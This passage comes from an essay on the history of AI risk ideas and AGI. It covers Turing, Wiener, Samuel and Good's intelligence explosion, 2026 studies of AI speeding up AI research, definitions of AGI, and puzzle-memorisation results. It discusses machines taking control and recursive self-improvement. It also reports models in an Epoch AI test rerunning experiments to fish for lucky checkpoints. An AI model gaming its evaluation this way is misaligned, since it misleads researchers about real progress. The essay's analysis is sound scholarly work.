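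### Turing's radio talk

Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, where a panel discussed each guest's talk. He was addressing a wider audience than the philosophers who had read about his imitation game. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, both of whom had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

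Turing supposed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible, and asked what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He argued that machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and dominate them.

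Turing's reasons do not fully support his conclusion. If machines do not die and can share what they learn, they may well come to know more than people, but he did not explain how greater knowledge would give them control. People might gradually hand over control because the machines made better decisions, or they might lose it against their will. He also gave no date for machines taking control, so this is not one of the forecasts he missed.

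### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener described how people could lose control of machines even if the machines were no more intelligent than people. He lectured on this in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version in May 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one newspaper headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil".

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main counterexample was an IBM checkers program that scored possible moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. The program also analyzed past games to identify which weights went with winning, and adjusted its own to match. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed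 it.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything such a machine did. But they might understand it too late, as a driver may not see a wall in time to stop. Being able to switch the machine off would not be enough, because its operators might not know in time that they should. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their bodies.

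The other part of the problem was that people rarely state exactly what they want. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine could learn to fight nuclear war only by playing war games, and if the scoring did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire".

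None of this requires human-level AI. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, and he declined to predict when a machine would play master chess. He overrated the chess programs of the day, calling them respectable amateurs in the same year that a ten-year-old novice beat one of the best known, but his argument depended on checkers rather than chess.

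He also made an argument that does depend on the machine being intelligent. He wrote that slave owners want slaves who are both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. This argument is less convincing, because enslaved people already have wishes that conflict with their owners', while a machine might be very intelligent without having any such wishes.

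Arthur Samuel, the man the checkers program had beaten, had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop. He answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which it reaches by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

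Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will of their own, but Wiener had not said that they did. In his example, the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. In a 1952 paper, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines came not from an independent will but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he again blamed the danger mostly on people, calling it "essentially intellectual laziness".

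The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether people can foresee the results of their instructions. Samuel had written every rule that his program used to learn, and in that sense everything it produced came from him. But he lost to it, so he could not have known which moves it would make. Safety depends mainly on whether people can foresee a machine's actions, and on this point Wiener had the much stronger argument. Samuel's own idea of subsidiary intentions helps explain the danger, since a machine can derive a harmful step from a harmless goal by following its rules correctly.

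Samuel had a better case about how serious the danger was at the time. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on what he called Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged the fears largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. This was a fair description of the previous twenty years, when most computers did routine work under close supervision and few learned anything. Wiener's argument concerned machines that learn and act faster than people can follow, so it applied to very few machines in use in 1981.

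### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had been a statistician in Turing's codebreaking team during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument can be set out in five steps, of which he left the fourth unstated:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
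2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition far better than people at every intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than people can.
4. People were able to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself, and its successors can do the same.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

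Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not say how they could make sure it would be docile, but he still thought human survival depended on building one early.

The definition in the first step is stricter than the argument requires. An intelligence explosion depends only on skill at designing machines, so a machine that excelled at AI research could in principle start one even if it was very bad at comforting a patient or negotiating a contract.

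The second step is true but incomplete. Design requires experiments, materials and equipment as well as thought, and a more intelligent designer may still have to wait for them. Good knew that equipment would be expensive, and in 1962 he put the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or between about $50 million and $5 billion.

The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose each new machine doubles the speed of research, and each improvement takes the same amount of work as the one before. If the first improvement takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third takes three, and all the later ones arrive within 24 months of the start. Now suppose each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second improvement then takes 18 months and the third 27, and the first five together take more than 13 years. The machines improve themselves in both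 cases, but there is an explosion only if the speed of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Good gave no reason to expect this, although he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

He also gave dates, which Muehlhauser collected.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, which could then design a better one | About 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 |
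| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

In 1959 he estimated that it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1½", if it happened within a century at all, which he thought likely.

Good's forecast changed mainly between the early 1960s and 1970, rather than slipping steadily as it appears to in the table. By 1970 he had pushed his central date back 16 years, though only about eight years had passed. The first two forecasts date from about the same time. The 1965 paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished its first draft in April 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper is also compatible with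 the 1962 forecast, since someone whose best guess is 1978 can also think that such a machine by 2000 is more likely than not. All the dates have now passed, and no machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

Good's 1962 reasoning helps explain the early dates. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans had been evolving for only about a million of them. Good inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby's intelligence would mostly take money, and a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more. People could educate this machine, much as Turing had proposed, and ask it to design a better one.

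Moravec later based his paradox on a similar argument from evolution. But Good treated the lizard as a stage that machines had to pass through first. Developers have largely skipped that stage, producing expert theorem provers before capable household robots. In the 1965 paper, Good also expected designers to need a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, but developers have managed with much less understanding than he expected.

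### Can AI do AI research?

Good's second step is easier to test now than it was in 1965, because AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports one example in its title. Post-training improves a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. Anthropic added that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

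These are companies' descriptions of their own products. In the autumn of 2026, two outside organisations published tests whose results seem at first to conflict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and took no payment. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

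METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR concluded that progress on clearly specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

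Faster progress in AI does not prove that AI itself caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement from Anthropic about the unusually fast improvement of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research.

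METR agreed that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the later acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

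The other test measured whether AI could complete a research project on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips, without internet access. Each model had to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had published too recently for the models to have seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

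GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human method's improvement, on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training and still did not match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as thinking of it.

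Both original models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whichever it was, the researchers wanted a better method, and the improvement they got was partly luck. This is a small example of Wiener's problem, and it is hard to reconcile with Samuel's account because no programmer had written a rule telling the models to do this.

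The two results are compatible because METR measured a company in which people and AI work together, while Epoch AI measured AI working alone. An assistant that can't run a project can still make an expert much faster by writing code and running experiments. Epoch AI's test also covered only one problem and compared the AI with a human success, although many human attempts to invent a training method fail too and researchers rarely publish them. Together, the studies support a modest version of Good's second step, in which machines can do a large share of the work of designing machines but can't yet do all of it well enough to replace the designers.

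### Why faster research is not yet an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep getting faster because each new model would speed up the work on the next. Even if METR's central estimate is right, a company that makes two years of progress in one year might not be in an explosion, since it might go on working at double the old speed indefinitely.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three stages how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

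- Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose methods used to account for half the growth, one unit out of two. Doubling the total to four while computing power still supplies one means that methods must supply three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If they used to account for two-thirds, the figure is two and a half. Cotra allows for two to three.
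- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve depends on the square root of each. Improving methods two to three times as fast with no extra experiments then takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

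Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. But the calculation depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller speed-up would produce the same result. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding tools alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, but noted that colleagues disagreed and that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

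Cotra's third stage raises the same difficulty that Good passed over. If AI can speed up researchers faster than ideas get harder to find, progress will keep accelerating, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it can't, the pace will level off, perhaps well above the old one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. But we can't tell from one doubling, measured with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, whether this is the start of an explosion or a single large gain in productivity. A second assessment that found the pace still rising, without a matching rise in computing power, would be much stronger evidence.

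### Influence and resemblance

People who worry about AI today often make similar arguments, though they did not always get them from Turing, Wiener or Good. Good's influence is the clearest. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which popularised the idea that superhuman machines would end human history as we know it, quotes Good's definition and argument.

Turing's influence on Good is less certain. They had worked together, and both expected machines to overtake people quickly. But Turing's machines improve by living indefinitely and talking to each other, whereas Good's improve by designing their successors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes both men in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI, which can establish who wrote first but not whether Good learned from Turing. Turing and Wiener did share one source, Samuel Butler, whom both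 cited.

Wiener's influence is the easiest to exaggerate. Freethink says his concerns have no doubt influenced those of his successors, and his sentence about the purpose put into a machine does sound like a summary of current research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, on the discussion site LessWrong, presents as a surprising discovery how much the 1960 paper overlapped with subjects the site had already been discussing. Some later writers have used Wiener directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the sentence in *Human Compatible* (2019), but by then others had been working on the problem for years.

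## How the early goals became AGI, and how historians read the connection

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it names. It was coined twice independently, in 1997 and around 2002, when few AI researchers still talked about machines with the full range of human abilities. Historians disagree about what connects AGI to the 1950s, and some doubt that the connection is much more than publicity.

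### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technique of building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud argued that self-copying machines could let a country multiply its weapons within days or hours, so starting late would be dangerous for any rival. He thought intelligent machines would make this worse. People had slowed the Cold War arms race by getting tired, making mistakes and resisting being sent to fight, and a fully automated war machine would do none of these things.

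In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud defined AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. AGI would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He had no plan for building it and wanted countries to agree on arms control before the race began.

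The phrase caught on only after other people thought of it again. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build broadly capable AI at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

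Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI", the term Kurzweil was using. The opposite term, "weak AI", sounded like an insult to the makers of programs such as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the name was imperfect, since no real system is completely general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

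In the book's preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, distinguished their subject from run-of-the-mill AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. They had a fair case that most of the field had given up this aim. In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Thomas Haigh notes that the dream of human-like intelligence vanished from textbooks once the early predictions had become embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave AI two central goals, to make computers more useful and to understand the principles that make intelligence possible. Elaine Rich's textbook of 1983 defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. (Haigh's column misprints "people" as "machines".)

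But the aim never quite disappeared. Lenat started Cyc in the 1980s, Newell developed Soar as a general model of the mind, and McCarthy was still writing about human-level AI in 2006. By then, researchers with this aim were a minority, and the new name, AGI, helped them find one another.

### What each definition requires

The Dartmouth conjecture is about what is possible in principle, so it could be true even if nobody ever built an intelligent machine. And a machine that learned everything from examples could match people without anyone writing the precise descriptions that the conjecture says are possible.

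Like human-level AI, AGI requires an actual machine, but its current definitions measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores machines on ten groups of abilities, including mathematics, working memory and vision, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. A machine can earn up to 10% for each group, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

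The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and rejects performance as the measure. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. But the rules limit how much computing an entry can use, and larger commercial models soon did much better.

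| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conjecture | That people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it | A finished machine |
| Human-level AI | A machine that does the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as people | Physical work |
| Gubrud's AGI | A machine that can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation | Consciousness and resemblance to the brain |
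| OpenAI's AGI | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Abilities with little market value |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A match for a well-educated adult in ten groups of abilities | Physical skills and specialised professional knowledge |
| Chollet's intelligence | Efficient learning of new skills | How much the system already knows |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. An assistant that did most paid work better than people, but relied on written notes because it could not store new memories, would meet OpenAI's definition. It could score no more than 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. A machine that matched an ordinary graduate in all ten groups would score 100%, but an ordinary graduate can't do the work of a surgeon or a tax lawyer without years of training, so the machine would not yet meet OpenAI's definition.

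The theorems of 2026 are a real example. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves famous conjectures can't score any higher there. This cap makes sense if the question is whether a machine has a typical graduate's abilities, but it also means machines could transform a science while their AGI score stays well below 100%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under Chollet's, and under a DeepMind scale that ranks systems by both breadth and depth of ability. Under a definition like OpenAI's, the claim could not be judged without evidence that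 the systems were replacing workers. The claim is persuasive partly because a well-educated adult is a demanding standard, even though the machine has to outperform that adult on only "many" tasks. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and newer systems might get different results.

Wording affects forecasts too. Aguilera Briones cites a survey that asked experts about two events that sound nearly the same. Their median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

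Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about what machines can do may never settle the argument, because people who choose different definitions value different things. This could well happen while machines are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. But a machine that learned, remembered and worked as well as the best people at everything would satisfy all the current definitions in the table, so the disagreement is mainly about machines that fall short of that.

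### The same goal with a new name

On the simplest reading, AGI is the founders' old goal. Turing hoped machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and Simon expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had handled. The founders also used the word "general". Newell, Shaw and Simon named their program the General Problem Solver, and in their 1976 Turing Award lecture Newell and Simon wrote about the means for "general intelligent action". Even Haigh, who has little sympathy for AGI, calls it a revival of the early dream.

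The resemblance is weaker for the Dartmouth proposal, which listed seven research problems and aimed at understanding intelligence as well as building it. A company could meet OpenAI's definition while learning very little about how thinking works. The people who named AGI also had their own reasons for wanting it. Gubrud's sources on intelligent machines were Moravec and Vinge, so his link to the early period was mostly indirect, through Vinge's use of Good. The ambition has therefore continued since the 1950s without much of the scientific programme that originally went with it.

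### An old brand for new technology

Haigh thinks the name "artificial intelligence" has done much to keep the dream going. He calls AI an intellectual brand that its founders invented to win funding for the Dartmouth workshop. A summary of one of his talks, published by the Vienna research institute IWM as *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the brand was applied to a "rotating cast of technologies" that had little to do with one another or with human thought. He credits early AI researchers with vital contributions to computing, but regards these as incidental to their aims.

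Haigh's best evidence is recent. In the 2010s, neural network researchers usually called their subject machine learning or deep learning. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher, wrote that many of them would be irritated to have their work called AI, because they associated the name with a long list of failed ideas. Haigh argues that by the time Wooldridge's book came out in 2021, they had started using the old name. He finds this remarkable because the computer industry usually does the opposite and invents new names to make old ideas exciting again.

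He attributes it to popular culture. Most people know artificial intelligence from films, books and games. If they were warned that large language models will kill us all, they would ask how, but they can already picture artificial intelligence doing so because everyone has seen a *Terminator* film. In Haigh's view, the name makes predictions of AGI sound plausible and leads customers to expect abilities that the products lack. His example is a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up and, when the other side challenged him, asked ChatGPT for copies.

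There are good reasons to doubt that the name was attached to unrelated technologies. "Neuron nets" were one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal, so neural networks belonged to AI from the beginning. Methods that have little else in common can also share a goal, as surgery and vaccination do in medicine. McCarthy chose the name to state the goal bluntly. He was also asking for money, but a name can attract sponsors and still be accurate. The reasons the name became popular also can't show whether predictions about AI are true.

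### Cars, goats and a golden sheep

Haigh also argued that ChatGPT was only faking intelligence, and in 2024 he tested it with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the original choice is right only one time in three and the car is behind the remaining door the other two times.

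ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them.

| Change | ChatGPT's reason for switching | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The host offers the open door, which has a goat | The car is now probably behind the open door | Stay |
| The open door shows the car | The car is now probably behind door 2 | It makes no difference |
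| All three doors hide goats | It improves the chance of winning the goat | It makes no difference |
| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | It improves the odds | It makes no difference |
| The contestant wants a goat | It improves the chance of winning the car | Stay |
| There are only two doors, and the host shows a goat behind door 2 | The car is certainly behind door 2 | Stay |

This was good evidence that ChatGPT was reproducing the answer to a familiar puzzle instead of working out the new one. But the test was very small, with six versions of one puzzle and one reported answer to each. Larger studies have since found the same weakness in other models and revealed more about its cause.

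*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on "unpuzzles", famous puzzles altered to make them easy. Even models that reasoned at length before answering gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the researchers put the same easy problems in a different setting, so the familiar wording had been misleading them. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models were almost perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

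Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 pairs of riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while a hundred people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Models that could recite more of the riddles from their opening words did better on the originals. For any one riddle, though, more memorisation went with worse answers to the altered version. The problem was not equally severe in every model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time overall. Extended reasoning might have helped the models, but all nine answered without it.

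Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested models both with and without extended reasoning. In their version of Monty Hall, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep that the contestant wants more than the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors, choosing at random if both hide sheep but never showing the car, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Each possible first choice had a probability of 1/3:

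- If the contestant chose the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one.
- If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it, so this is ruled out.
- If the contestant chose the car, the host had an even chance of showing the ordinary sheep.

The remaining cases have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the contestant already has the golden sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay. The three mathematicians' companion paper, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), reaches the same conclusion with Bayes's theorem. Several models recommended switching.

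The models that Avena and colleagues tested averaged 0.59 out of 1 on 20 counterintuitive problems and 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with extended reasoning, averaged 0.84 on the counterintuitive problems. Scores on famous paradoxes fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised them, whereas disguising the unpuzzles had helped. Both findings would make sense if models rely on memory when a problem looks familiar, which helps when the remembered answer is still right but hurts when someone has changed the problem.

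Neither of the 2026 studies tested the models released that autumn, but *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested some newer ones. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 text puzzles written by people, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. These were not altered versions of classic puzzles, so the scores don't show whether the newest models would still recommend switching in Haigh's puzzles.

Haigh went beyond his evidence when he concluded that ChatGPT was faking, and his conclusion fits present models badly. The autumn's mathematical models could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist, and a proof checker rejects an argument that contradicts itself, however eloquent it is. A system can reason well and still be misled by a resemblance, as people were when they missed half of the real riddles. The puzzle results do support Haigh's criticism of exam scores. Companies and journalists had treated success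 in human exams as a sign that AGI was close, but a high score shows little if the training data contained similar questions and answers.

### Who paid for the research

Some historians explain early AI mainly by its sponsors, and Haigh's column on the 1970s in Communications of the ACM summarises three such accounts. Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), argues that ARPA made AI part of a desperate attempt to enclose the United States in a bubble of high technology, and that military concerns with command and control shaped Licklider's plans for interactive computing. Yarden Katz argues that AI has consistently served militarism, American imperialism and capitalism, and that its changes of method distract from this. Johnnie Penn objects that the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic methods, makes the field's military past look apolitical.

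There is plenty of evidence that the military supported early AI research. Newell and Simon began working together at RAND, which existed to support the Air Force, and they relied on RAND's computer and a RAND programmer. The Navy paid for the perceptron, and the Air Force and Navy supported Minsky's early work at MIT. In the 1950s, military agencies provided about 80% of federal money for research and development.

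Haigh replies that AI was not exceptional in taking military money, which supported most computing projects of the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1950s IBM earned more from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. AI cost very little compared with projects such as the SAGE air defence network. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers", who diverted a little of the Cold War money to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had a "wildly indulgent master". Minsky reportedly thought defence money less corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education Department would have been. McCarthy, whose parents had raised him as a communist, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s.

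These examples are stronger evidence of what the researchers wanted than of how the money affected their work. Even a sponsor that asks for nothing in return decides which laboratories can afford a computer. When the sponsor changed its terms in the 1970s, Nilsson's group had to turn from robots to decision aids. On the other hand, Katz's argument can't by itself explain why one technical approach succeeded and another failed, because military agencies funded both the perceptron and symbolic AI.

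Companies and investors now have much of the influence that the Pentagon once had. Haigh defends the founders, but he worries about today's AI because a few extremely wealthy men control so much of it. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also decides when a company can say it has built one, which may affect the company's valuation, contracts and regulation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some terms of their partnership depended on it.

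### More than one line of descent

Other historians question whether AI has a single history. In *Weird A.I.*, Benjamin Lindquist (2026) objects to standard accounts that present computing as an Enlightenment project of calculation and control. He argues that the mid-century designers of neural networks deliberately sought the uncanny and allowed for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought. He calls the result "weird AI", meaning probabilistic, associative systems that behave as if they feel.

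This recovers something that definitions of AGI mostly ignore. Gubrud said explicitly that his machines need not be conscious, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a machine can work out what others think or feel, not whether it acts as if it had feelings itself. But the contrast is easily overstated. Rosenblatt, the best-known designer of neural networks, said that love, hope and despair were beyond his machine. And the Dartmouth proposal, whose authors included the future leaders of symbolic AI McCarthy and Minsky, suggested that creative thinking might need randomness guided by intuition.

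*History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), by Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, describes AI's history as a web of research threads and rejects the story of a steady series of breakthroughs. Ideas appear, change, combine and fade, and researchers may find a use for an abandoned idea decades later. According to the Brussels university VUB (2026), the three want different theories and methods to coexist, and fear that the focus on generative AI is crowding out alternatives. Van Trijp studies how the meanings of words arise and change between speakers, and contrasts this with statistical language models, which mainly capture how a language is now.

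Neural networks are a good example of what they mean. Most of the field had abandoned them by 1970, but they have produced most of the recent successes. The Lean proofs combine them with formal logic, which comes from a different tradition. But the pattern is much easier to see afterwards. Many abandoned ideas were bad, and knowing which ideas returned is little help in deciding which of the others to fund.

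### Which readings need the technology to fail

Haigh wrote that language models were less likely to produce new ideas because they build their sentences one word at a time from patterns in human writing. He also thought a technology so good at faking intelligence was unlikely to be the best basis for real intelligence. The results of 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that surprised even a specialist, count heavily against the first judgement and weaken the second.

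The historical part of his argument, that the term "artificial intelligence" spread because it appealed to sponsors and filmgoers, could be true even if the machines had worked perfectly from the start. But the brand thesis was persuasive partly because the machines fell short of the name, and that gap is now much smaller.

Arguments about power become more important as the technology improves, because it matters more who controls a machine when the machine is useful. Edwards's account is a partial exception because he described the military's aim as impossible, and better machines could make parts of it possible. Better machines also make Haigh's defence of the founders harder to apply to their successors, because it is easier to forgive researchers for spending military money on their own interests when the results are of little use in war.

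The case for continuity is based on what researchers aimed to do, so it holds whether or not anyone achieves those aims. But if neural networks reach human-level AI, the founders will have been right about the goal and mostly wrong about how to reach it. Minsky and Papert expected that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, and networks with many layers now do much of what Minsky predicted in 1967.

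Lindquist's history would also hold if the field succeeded, and so would the account by Steels, Dooms and van Trijp of a web of ideas. Their warning about lost alternatives is less certain to hold. If one approach keeps working, neglecting the others may harm engineering less than they fear, but it could still do science considerable harm, because nobody can yet tell from a network's weights how it found a proof.

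## What a record of missed dates can and cannot prove about AGI

People who doubt that AGI is close often point to the founders' missed dates. They don't have to deny that current AI works. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, wrote in September that AI is not vaporware, meaning a product that a company announces and never delivers, but that "the A.I. future" is. The argument from past failure goes like this:

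1. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers forecast human-level AI within a few decades.
2. They were wrong.
3. People who forecast AGI soon are now in much the same position.
4. Their forecasts therefore deserve little weight.

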